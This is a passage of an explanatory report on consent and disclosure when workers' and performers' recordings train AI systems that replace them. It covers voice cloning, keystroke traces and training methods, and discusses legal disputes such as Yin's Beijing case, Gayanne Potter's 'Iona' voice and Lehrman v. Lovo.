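# Consent and disclosure when a person's recorded outputs train their own replacement

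## What it means for a recording to train a replacement

An AI system can learn a job from recordings of people doing it. An audiobook narrator's old sessions can give a speech program its voice, and a support worker's chat logs can train a chatbot to answer customers. The person usually made those recordings for some other purpose, or let an employer make them. The disputes are about whether agreeing to the recording also meant agreeing to the training, and what the person should have been told beforehand.

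In this report, a *recorded output* is anything a person produces that someone captures and keeps. A *replacement* is a system trained on such outputs that does work the same person, or others in the trade, would otherwise do for pay.

Recorded outputs fall into four kinds:

- voice and likeness, such as a voicemail greeting;
- finished work, such as a post on a travel blog;
- activity traces, which are logs of how someone works, such as the clicks and keystrokes of a payroll clerk filling in a spreadsheet;
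- judgments, such as the choice a chatbot user makes when the screen shows two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats those everyday choices as training data.

One event can produce several kinds of recorded output. A recorded sales call contains the seller's voice and a trace of how the seller works, and a supervisor who scores the call adds a judgment.

### How a recording becomes a substitute

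Nearly all these systems use a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's output resembles the training examples. A developer can then specialise the model by *fine-tuning*, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples, or by *conditioning*, which leaves the parameters unchanged and supplies an example with each request.

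Voice cloning uses both training and conditioning. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, trained a speech model on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. The model can then condition on a three-second clip of a new speaker to produce new sentences in that voice. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes three forms of conditioning. The model can continue the clip as though the new sentence came next, which requires a transcript; work from one compact numerical summary of the speaker; or take in the clip as a sequence of sound units, without a transcript. Fine-tuning needs far more material. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) used one to three hours of speech from each speaker. Quality still depends heavily on the type of speech. When Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*,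 compared cloning systems on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech, this explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system.

Finished work enters a language model through prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard account. The model treats a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and assigns it the probability

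$$p(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

and training raises that probability across the whole collection. Every text adjusts the same shared parameters, so whatever the model gains from one travel blog ends up mixed with what it gains from all the others. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, trained on 300 billion tokens, by the figure that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, give. A model built this way can write a passable travel guide although nobody set out to copy any particular travel writer.

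Activity traces need more preparation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, built a tool that runs in the background on a person's computer and records the screen and every mouse and keyboard signal. A single task can yield thousands of small events. The software merges these into meaningful actions (a run of key presses becomes one typed phrase) and pairs each action with an image of the screen from just before it. For clicks, it uses an image from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the button would reveal where the person clicked. An agent trained on these pairs learns to predict the person's next action from the screen. The dataset covers 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

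The logs alone were not enough. An agent trained directly on them completed 4.4 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. After the team had another AI model write out a reason for each step and made other changes, their largest agent reached 45 per cent in 2025. Wang and colleagues' annotators had signed consent forms, but other sources of traces involve no such step. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracts clicks and typing automatically from screen-recorded tutorials on the web. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) recounts that Meta has tracked its own employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train agents.

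A *skill file* is a set of written instructions that an existing AI agent loads before starting work, without any change to the model's parameters. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates such a file from a colleague's chat logs, documents, emails and screenshots. One part of the file records the colleague's procedures, standards and rules of thumb, such as checking a program's authentication before raising lesser points. The other part records how the colleague phrases things and when they push back. A user can correct the file in plain language ("he would not say that") and the software revises it. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the file faithfully models the person, and they do not test how well an agent using it does the person's job. Still, the method takes few resources and is easy to spread, and by late May 2026 their public gallery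 listed 215 skills.

Judgments take an indirect route, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score $r$ that accounts for their choices. In the usual formula, which Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for question $x$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

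The reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that 73 per cent will choose an answer that scores one point higher than the other. Only the gap matters, so a score has no meaning on its own. A second stage of training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model already replaces the raters in a sense, since it can grade any number of further answers without further input from them.

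### Three kinds of replacement

The same technique can produce quite different results for the people in the recordings.

The plainest kind of replacement is a *copy of one identifiable person*, such as a cloned voice that listeners recognise, or a skill file that imitates a named colleague even though it has no voice or face. An *anonymous substitute*, such as a stock voice reading an audiobook or a chatbot with a stock name, does the same job without resembling anybody. A *labour-saving tool* leaves people in the job but may reduce the number needed.

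Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a tool of this last sort among 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. The supplier had fine-tuned GPT-3 on records of support conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The tool suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents, who were in effect learning from the best workers' conversations, improved by 30 per cent, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

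With a 15 per cent gain, the same number of issues takes about 13 per cent fewer hours. A company could respond by cutting staff or by hiring more novices, since novices are now worth more, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data cannot show which. Industry headcounts do not settle the question either. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, whereas Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call-centre employment is still growing fast. The two may be counting different workforces, and headcounts alone cannot separate the effect of AI from other influences on employment.

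These differences matter for consent because a person can object only to a use they can find. A copy is the easiest to trace because friends or customers recognise the voice, which is how lawsuits over cloned voices tend to begin, and because the developer had to supply a sample of that person's speech. But recognising the voice doesn't show which recording was used, and three seconds of audio could have come from almost anywhere. It also doesn't reveal the many other speakers whose voices were used to train the underlying model.

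An employer that trains a labour-saving tool on its own staff's chats can know whose chats it used if it keeps records. It needs to know this to give top performers' chats more weight, for example. The staff may not know whether their own chats were used.

An anonymous substitute built on a general model is the hardest to trace, because its output does not identify any contributor and the contributions have merged. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the task of linking outputs to training data "still largely unsolved", and add that commercial services do not disclose what they trained on. Text matching can sometimes find the source of a fact, but not of a style. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take a text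 that a model has generated, adjust the model towards and away from it, and measure how much the model's fit to each training example changes. Their method beat earlier ones, but they tested it on models whose training data they knew, and an outsider does not have that information.

One person's recordings may also have little effect on the trained system. *Traceprop* (2026) reports tests of methods for predicting how individual training examples affected a small pretrained model after fine-tuning. The best method's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the true effects, where 1 would be perfect. The paper's explanation is that such a model "barely depends on any single fine-tuning example". This result covers one small model on one task. If it holds more widely, a contributor could be right that the system learned from people like them and still be unable to show that their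 own recordings made any difference.

### Consent, disclosure and the rules that apply

Consent is permission, and its value depends on four conditions. It should be *informed*, meaning that the person knows what will be recorded and what will come of it. It should be *specific*, covering a definite set of uses (its *scope*) rather than any use the recording's holder later thinks of. It should be *freely given*, so that refusing carries no penalty. It should also be *revocable*, though how much withdrawal achieves after a model has learned from the recording is a separate question. European data-protection law requires all four. Contract law is less demanding, and a signed release can bind a performer who later changes their mind.

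*Disclosure* is a narrower term that means telling people about the recording and its uses, whether or not they have any say. A company that tells callers "this call may be recorded" discloses that possibility without asking for agreement. Informed consent, however, requires disclosure.

Workers usually know only part of how their output will be used. Kathryn Sullivan worked at Commonwealth Bank in Australia for 25 years and, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*, spent the last few writing scripts and testing responses for the bank's chatbot. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she recalls being excited at the thought of losing the menial tasks. According to the Kyabram Free Press' *Workers call for more involvement in AI adoption*, she did not know she was training the chatbot to do her work. In July 2025 the bank cut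 her job and 44 others. It reversed the cuts after her union brought a case before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank's chairman told shareholders "We made a mistake". Sullivan was offered a different role from her old one and took redundancy. If the bank had not yet planned the cuts while she was writing scripts, it had nothing definite to tell her, and any rule that requires informed consent has to account for such cases.

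Four bodies of rules bear on such cases, and they overlap.

**Contract law** enforces what the parties agreed, whether in a job contract, a performer's release, a union agreement or a website's terms of service. These terms can be broad. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives the example of Reddit, which gathered users' posts under its terms and later licensed them to Google for $60 million a year.

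**Rights in identity** let people control the use of their name, face and often voice. American law has the right of publicity, which concerns commercial use. Civil-law countries, including China, recognise personality rights separate from copyright.

**Copyright** gives the owner of an original work control over copying it. The owner is often an employer or publisher rather than the person who made the work. Copyright does not protect a style, a method or the sound of a voice.

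**Data protection** law governs the use of information about identifiable people, including recorded calls and keystroke logs. Under European law, every use needs a legal basis, and consent is one of several.

Qian and Yu argue that neither data protection law nor intellectual property law covers a worker's tacit know-how, the judgment that comes with practice. The claim seems too strong for raw records, since a chat log with a worker's name on it is plainly personal data. It is more convincing once someone has condensed the log into a page of anonymous instructions.

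### A call-centre worker

Call centres record nearly everything, and some now also analyse the recordings by machine. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI to score staff calls against more than 50 criteria.

*Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues, 2025) describes building an AI sales agent from recorded calls. The researchers sampled about 1,000 sales calls, sorted them by the quality of the human agent, and studied about 40 of the best. From these and further calls they compiled a playbook of openings, product facts and answers to objections for an existing voice model to follow. Seven evaluators scored the system on 22 criteria without knowing which calls were human. It matched human agents at introductions and product explanation but was worse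 at handling objections. The team then revised the playbook and fine-tuned the model on 50 question-and-answer pairs and a dozen well-handled objections, and its scores for objections and sales drive rose by roughly 20 per cent. They describe such agents as aids to human staff rather than wholesale replacements, and note that the playbook can also serve as a manual for new human staff. A company that says it records calls "for training purposes" could therefore mean training staff or building an AI agent.

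Ruth is an invented worker whose circumstances follow these real ones. She has sold broadband by phone for the same telecoms company for eight years and does not belong to a union. Her contract, which she signed on her first day, lets the company record calls "for training and quality purposes", and callers hear the same words. The company keeps the audio, a transcript and a score for every call, along with a log of what she clicks and types.

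In Ruth's eighth year, the company gives 1,000 recordings to a supplier, which picks the best 40 for its playbook. Twelve of the 40 are hers. For two months she also corrects the new system's draft answers. Her manager tells her only that she is helping to test an assistant. The finished system speaks in a stock voice that sounds nothing like hers. The supplier did not clone her voice, though a few seconds of any call would have been enough, and the company did not buy a tool that prompts human agents with her best lines. The company cuts her team from 30 people to 12, and Ruth loses her job. She received no extra pay for the recordings or the corrections. A month later, a former colleague tells her about the playbook, and she writes to the company asking it to stop using her calls.

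## Permission to record a voice and permission to imitate it

Ruth's employer recorded her voice for eight years but never cloned it. If it had, she would probably have said that she had agreed to be recorded but not imitated, and the company would have pointed to the words "training and quality purposes" in her contract. Disputes like this about the scope of consent are hardest to settle when the contract is older than the technology, because neither side had cloning in mind when they signed.

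### What a buyer of broad rights has bought

The case for asking again starts with the fee, which reflects the worth of one recorded performance. A clone can produce any number of performances that the performer never gave, and it can compete with the performer for the next job. The original fee is unlikely to have covered that. The performer also could not have knowingly agreed to cloning before anyone had built the technology. And since the buyer usually writes the contract, a buyer who wants cloning rights can easily ask for them by name.

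Buyers reply that performers often sell broad rights on purpose. A release for "all media now known or later devised" would mean little if every later invention fell outside it. The buyer took the risk that the recording would be worthless, and so should keep any gain. A duty to ask again would let one performer block a new use of an old catalogue, or make the catalogue unusable if nobody can find the performer.

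American courts have dealt with this problem in copyright for decades, mostly by interpreting each contract's wording. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that a 1939 licence allowing Disney to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* also covered home video. In 2002 the same court refused Random House an interim order against a publisher of electronic books, although authors had earlier given Random House the right to publish their works "in book form".

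These precedents help the buyer of a voice less than they seem to. A home video of *Fantasia* shows the same film, whereas a clone speaks sentences the performer never spoke. A copyright licence covers the recording, so where the law also gives people a right in their voice, the buyer may still lack permission to imitate it.

### Yin's recordings

The Beijing Internet Court reached that conclusion on 23 April 2024, in China's first ruling on AI voice infringement. The claimant, a dubbing artist whom the published accounts call Yin, had made a recording for a media company, which owned the copyright. The media company gave the audio to a software company and allowed it to use, copy and modify it, commercially or otherwise. The software company made a text-to-speech product using only Yin's recording. A third company bought access to the product and built it into an app. Yin then heard his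 voice in videos on popular platforms, narrating things he had never recorded, and traced it to the app.

He sued those three companies and two others in the chain of sale. According to the case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the court treated his voice as a personality right, which he held regardless of who owned the recording. China's Civil Code applies its rules on likeness to voices, and one of those rules bars the copyright owner of a portrait from publishing it without the sitter's consent. By the same reasoning, the media company could license its recording but not imitations of the speaker's voice, so the broad wording of its licence to the software company made no difference.

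Under the court's *identifiability test*, a speaker's right extends to an AI voice if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can associate it with that speaker from its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. A voice actor therefore does not have to be famous, since it may be enough that people who hire voice actors would recognize the voice.

Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. The court awarded 250,000, taking into account the prices of similar products and how often people had played this one. The media company and the software company had to pay it jointly. The app company paid nothing because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had good reason to think that the seller had permission. It still had to apologise to Yin, as did the software company. The court didn't order the products' removal because they were already off the market. The accounts agree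 on who paid and who apologised, but differ on who infringed. WIPO names three companies, while the Supreme People's Court's version, translated in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025), names all five.

The ruling gives businesses that are the final buyers of a voice a fairly weak reason to check that the speaker gave permission. A company that pays a normal price and has no cause for suspicion may have to apologize and give up the product, but it would not owe damages.

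A second Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. In December 2024 a court in Chengdu heard a voice actor's claim that "Meng Shuai", an app's voice, copied his own. He submitted four voiceprint reports that put the similarity between 88 and 95 per cent. The developer submitted two that put it at about 65 and 63 per cent, and said it had trained its model on open-source or properly licensed data. According to Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, the judges listened to samples and noted some similarity, but found that the general public would not connect the voice with the actor and that he had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits". Nobody appealed, and the judgment is final.

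Marks & Clerk criticise the court for setting aside objective evidence and for demanding recognition by the general public, a requirement that would leave almost every working voice actor without protection. The first criticism is weaker because six reports on the same pair of voices produced figures from 63 to 95 per cent, so the results evidently depend a good deal on who does the measuring.

Nobody disputed that the product in Yin's case came from Yin's recording. But the Chengdu court did not make the developer disclose its training data, so nobody established whether the actor's voice was in it, and he had to rely on resemblance alone. In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court named Yin's case "typical", signalling that lower courts should follow it. That favours the broader test of recognition, but it does not help an actor who cannot find out what a developer trained on.

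### Gayanne Potter and "Iona"

British performers have less legal protection. Jennifer Cass, a lawyer at Dentons, said in the BBC's *Stop using my voice* that the United Kingdom has no protection for image and voice as such.

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voiceover artist, made recordings in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells text-to-speech software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to the company's website, where she found "Iona", an AI voice that the company advertised with a picture of a red-haired woman in a glen. She was certain that the voice was hers. In May 2025 ScotRail, the publicly owned train operator, began using Iona for announcements. Potter read about it in the news, along with complaints from passengers that it sounded robotic.

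She accepts that she signed standard terms giving ReadSpeaker the rights in the recordings. According to Brady's *AI stole my voice*, her case against the company is that she could not have consented to a form of AI that did not yet exist. She also says that she expected the voice to read text aloud for e-learning and for people with impaired sight, and that ReadSpeaker told her agent in 2021 that it would not sell her data to third parties. ReadSpeaker has said publicly only that it has a contract with her about the use of her voice and has answered her lawyer's concerns several times.

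The point about technology is probably her weakest. She says she expected software that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, and ReadSpeaker was already in that business. The alleged promise about third parties matters more. If her account of the messages is accurate, a court would have to decide whether they were part of the agreement or whether the standard terms overrode them. Her lawyer, Mathilde Pavis, says that the contract excludes pornographic uses. ReadSpeaker could argue from this that the parties considered which uses to forbid and did not forbid train announcements.

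No court has ruled on any of this. In February 2025 Potter's lawyers complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, arguing that a recognisable voice is personal data. The regulator declined to take the case because ReadSpeaker was in Sweden and had no customers using the voice in Britain. It did not decide whether ReadSpeaker needed Potter's consent, and European data-protection law might have allowed the company another legal basis. ScotRail bought the voice after that decision, which undermines the regulator's point about British customers.

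ScotRail at first said it had no plans to remove Iona and that Potter should take the matter up with ReadSpeaker. After people raised it with ministers and in the Scottish Parliament, the government's transport agency announced that ScotRail would find an alternative, the BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reported. According to the BBC's *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row* (2025), the replacement is another AI voice, which comes from Vannessa Sloan, who works in ScotRail's customer information team. ScotRail chose her from eight employees who recorded samples, and she then recorded station names and other material over 18 studio sessions. The company planned to extend her voice to the rest of its trains during 2026.

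Potter got her voice off the trains through publicity, without establishing any right to have it removed. When ScotRail introduced the new announcer, ReadSpeaker was still offering Iona for sale.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Potter's dispute is partly about what she agreed to. The actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a federal case in New York, asked what the recordings were for and have the answers in writing.

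Lovo sells a text-to-speech subscription service. Its staff used pseudonyms to approach two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. They told Lehrman that the recordings were for internal academic research. When he asked for a guarantee, they replied that they would not use the scripts for anything else. They told Sage that she was recording test scripts for radio advertisements, which nobody outside the company would hear and so would "not require rights of any sort". Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400.

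The actors say they later heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. They then found that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, and that an investor presentation had played Sage's original recording next to her clone. They sued on 16 grounds, on behalf of themselves and other voice actors.

On 10 July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. His main rulings were these:

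| Claim | Ruling of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes forward |
| New York right of publicity | Goes forward |
| New York consumer protection | Goes forward in part |
| Copyright: use of Sage's actual recording in marketing | Goes forward |
| Copyright: training the model on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright: the clones' output | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark and false-advertising law | Dismissed |
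| Fraud | Dismissed |

The contract claim survived because the messages on Fiverr could form a binding contract, even under screen names. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami explain in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that the judge found the price, the recordings and the limits on their use definite enough to enforce. Fiverr's standard terms also supported the claim, because they give a buyer of voice work only basic rights unless the buyer pays extra for commercial or broadcast use, which Lovo had not done. The fraud claim failed largely because it restated the contract claim.

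Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law prohibit using a person's voice for advertising or trade without consent. Lovo argued that the law did not apply because the voices carried invented names, and the judge answered that this would open a huge loophole. Lovo also argued that the legislature had covered digital replicas (computer-made voices or likenesses of identifiable real people) only for the dead, in a 2021 amendment, but the judge found nothing to suggest that the amendment had removed protection from the living. Finally, Lovo argued that the actors had missed the one-year time limit, and the judge replied that each new clip arguably used the voice again.

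This part of the case may help the actors less than it appears to. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a legal commentary on the ruling, notes that New York's statute deals mainly with advertising, while much of the actors' loss may come from the product itself.

The consumer-protection claim is based on Lovo's promise to give customers full commercial rights in the voices. If Lovo did not have those rights, subscribers paid for something worth less than promised, and the actors lost work to a competitor that could not lawfully supply what it was selling.

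The judge let only one of the actors' copyright claims go ahead, Sage's claim over the playing of her actual recording. The copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds themselves, so a newly generated sentence does not infringe it, however close the imitation. The judge also dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings, because the complaint did not explain, even in general terms, what training is or which of the actors' exclusive rights it infringed. He let them try again, and told Lovo that it would then need to argue properly for fair use, an American defence for some unlicensed copying, which it had raised in a single sentence.

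Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for liquidating a company, before either side got an answer. Oetken halted the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on a further motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. Because Lovo has so little, even a complete victory might bring Lehrman, Sage and any voice actors who joined them very little each.

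### Laws that set the scope in advance

Some legislatures have tried to settle these questions before anyone signs. California's AB 2602, in force since the start of 2025, deals with clauses in service contracts. It makes a clause unenforceable when three conditions hold together:

- the clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of how the buyer means to use the replica;
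- the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union contract that covers them.

The statute does not define how specific the wording must be. "Narration of the company's safety videos" would presumably pass and "any use in any medium" would not, but "audiobooks", with no titles or number of years, might or might not. The statute also makes an exception for uses that fit the contract and the basic character of the original recording. Because all three conditions must hold, a performer with a lawyer can still be bound by a vague clause.

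AB 2602 applies to new performances by a replica from 1 January 2025 onwards, even under contracts signed earlier. A release from 2021 that says nothing specific about replicas may therefore fail to authorise what a clone says today. California has thus largely accepted the argument for asking again, at least for performers who had nobody to negotiate for them. But the statute only removes the buyer's permission. To win damages, the performer still needs some other right, such as the right of publicity. New York's very similar contract rule took effect on the same date.

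Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice directly, whatever the contract says about the recording. It defines a voice as a sound that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether the voice is real or simulated. The act also covers companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. That rule would cover a service selling unlicensed clones of named singers, but it might not cover a general speech model that can imitate anyone from a three-second clip, since most of the model's uses could be lawful.

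There is still no federal equivalent. The NO FAKES bill would create a national right in one's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as McDermott (2026) reports in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The 2025 Senate version would have limited any licence granted by a living person to ten years and required it to include a reasonably specific description of the uses.

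Denmark's law is also still a bill. The culture ministry's first draft, sent out for comment in July 2025, proposed to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, and performers against imitations of their performances. Under the performers' clause, as translated in Teilmann-Lock's *Copyright extension* (2025), nobody may make such an imitation available to the public without the performer's consent until 50 years after the performer's death. The law was to take effect on 31 March 2026. Instead, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament on 8 October 2026 and hoped to have it in force at the new year. Satire would remain legal, though Stampe admits that courts will find the line hard to draw. The proposal is unusual in placing a personality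 right inside copyright law. Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (2026) notes a debate in the European Union over whether it belongs there and whether new rights are necessary at all.

All these rules apply only to recognisable imitations. The Danish draft covers sharing one with the public, and AB 2602 covers using one in place of the performer. None of them requires permission to train on a voice if the output sounds like somebody else. They would not protect Ruth, because the system trained on her calls speaks in a stock voice.

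### Whether consent can do this work

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue that consent suits a medical procedure, which has known risks and a definite end, much better than it suits AI training. They doubt the assumption behind rules such as AB 2602 that a better-drafted permission would solve the problem.

They describe three difficulties with consent. The *scope problem* is that nobody can foresee everything a trained system will produce. In their example, a voice actor agrees to narrate audiobooks, but the same model could then use the voice for hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice. The *temporality problem* is that training has no natural end. A person consents at one moment, but the recording's influence stays in the model, and removing it may require retraining. The *autonomy trap* is that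 a free choice can reduce a person's later freedom, for instance by creating a synthetic double that speaks against their wishes.

The disputes over cloned voices support only part of this account. Lehrman and Sage foresaw the uses that mattered to them. They asked about those uses and received clear answers, and they allege that Lovo then did what it had said it would not do. Nobody asked Yin about AI. Potter's case comes closest to the scope problem, because she signed broad terms and did not imagine where her voice would end up. But she failed to foresee a kind of customer, and a contract can name kinds of customer. Sloan knew which company would use her voice and for what, although she could not have listed every announcement it would make.

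Pistilli and Trevelin are right that no permission can list every sentence, but a person can still give informed consent to a category of sentences, as actors do when they let a studio rewrite the script. The main weakness is enforcement, because an exclusion such as the one in Potter's contract protects the speaker only if the seller can control what its customers type.

Withdrawal was also simpler in these cases than the temporality problem suggests. The companies in Yin's case took their products off the market, and ReadSpeaker could stop selling Iona tomorrow without retraining anything else. When a product consists of one person's voice, ending the use means ending the product, and the hard part is finding someone with the power to order it. The problem Pistilli and Trevelin describe is much more serious for the thousands of speakers in a general model's training data.

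The autonomy trap fits Potter's case well. She says that "competing with a robotic version of yourself" adds insult to injury in a trade that is already hard. Any binding contract limits later choices, and few people would call a musician unfree for having sold a back catalogue, but a cloned voice can also do new work that the speaker might have been hired for. That difference is a good reason to limit how long a cloning licence can last, as the 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill did. It is a weaker reason to give up on consent for cloned voices, because the speaker, the product and its main uses can all be known before recording begins.

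### A voice with a different source

Suppose Vannessa Sloan had happened to sound so much like Gayanne Potter that passengers could not tell the new announcer from Iona. Sloan would have consented to everything, and ScotRail would have used none of Potter's recordings. But Potter's friends would still think they heard her on the train, and clients looking for that sort of voice could still buy a synthetic one.

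Taken literally, the Beijing court's identifiability test would favour Potter, since it depends on whom listeners recognise. So would Tennessee's definition of a voice, which includes simulations. There is also an American precedent from before AI. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over a television advertisement in which one of her former backing singers had imitated her on instructions. The backing singer's willingness did not protect Ford. But the court confined its ruling to deliberate imitation of a widely known voice to sell something.

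Sloan also has a claim, because it is her voice. If Potter could forbid its use, whoever reached the market first would control every voice that resembled theirs. Oetken rejected the trademark claims against Lovo partly for this reason, since a newcomer who naturally sounded like Lehrman or Sage could be sued just for working. The duty to tolerate some similarity that the Chengdu court applied has the same justification, although the court did not find out where the voice had come from.

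The fairest test is probably whether the developer was trying to imitate a particular person. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice named Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an invitation to voice the product, said that it sounded eerily like her. The company said that it had hired a different actress, who used her own natural voice. If so, that actress's consent covers the use of her recordings, but it does not show why OpenAI chose her. Casting notes, comparisons with recordings of the person the voice resembles, or an earlier approach to that person could help show the reason, and the developer holds nearly all of this evidence. A court that expects performers to tolerate a resemblance should therefore require the developer to show whom it recorded and how it chose them.

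Under that rule, Sloan keeps her job provided that ScotRail did not pick her for sounding like Iona, and Potter has to tolerate the competition as she would from any human rival with a similar voice. But a human rival can only be in one studio at a time, while a clone of Sloan's voice could take every booking that either woman might have had. A duty to tolerate a similar voice that seems fair between two people is therefore harder to defend when one of the voices is a product.

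## Copying someone's work to build a competing system

Few readers could tell which books a chatbot was trained on, whereas listeners can recognise a cloned voice, so writers and publishers have mostly sued over the use of their work in training. Copyright applies because developers have to copy texts to train on them. The actors suing Lovo never properly explained this copying to their judge. Judges in three other American cases heard full arguments about it, and they disagree on whether it matters that the trained system competes with the people whose work it was trained on.

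### Fair use and market harm

To decide whether unlicensed copying is *fair use*, an American court weighs four factors, which the Authors Guild, an association of American writers, sets out in its account of one of these cases:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new;
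2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts;
3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts weigh the factors together, so a defendant can win two of them and still lose. Judges often call the fourth, market harm, the most important. Besides the sales the defendant has already taken, the court considers what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and it includes markets that the owner has not entered yet but probably would. Losses count only if they come from the new work taking the old one's place. The Supreme Court explained in 1994 that a savage parody may kill demand for a song, much as a bad review would, without doing the kind of harm that copyright is concerned with.

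Three quite different losses go by the name of market harm in the AI cases.

Everyone agrees that a *replacement copy* competes with the original. For example, if a chatbot prints a newspaper's article on request, the reader doesn't need to pay the newspaper.

A *lost licence fee* is money that the developer would have paid for permission to train. Suppose a developer copies a textbook without asking, and the publisher would have charged $500. The publisher is $500 worse off only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court is trying to decide, so counting the fee can be circular. If every lost fee counted, no use could be fair. A federal appeals court faced this problem in 1994, in a case about the oil company Texaco, which had photocopied journal articles for its researchers. The court decided to count only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to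 develop, and publishers were already selling photocopying licences through a clearing house. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*, a filing by 15 law professors, Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025) also argue that counting lost licence fees need not be circular.

*Market dilution* occurs when many new works compete with existing ones without copying any particular one. A romance novelist might lose a third of her readers to machine-written romances that contain none of her sentences. This kind of loss most resembles being replaced at work, but it is also the hardest to fit into copyright, which lets anyone write a competing romance.

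### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters's legal research service, Westlaw, publishes American court opinions with *headnotes*, its editors' short summaries of the points of law each opinion decides. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a rival search engine that would answer a lawyer's plain-English question with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them, but it also needed examples of good answers to train the search engine.

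Ross trained its legal search engine on memos supplied by a contractor, according to the appeal judgment by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The contractor's drafters wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which they labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. The search engine never showed customers a headnote, but it was in effect learning the Westlaw editors' judgment of which passage supports which point of law.

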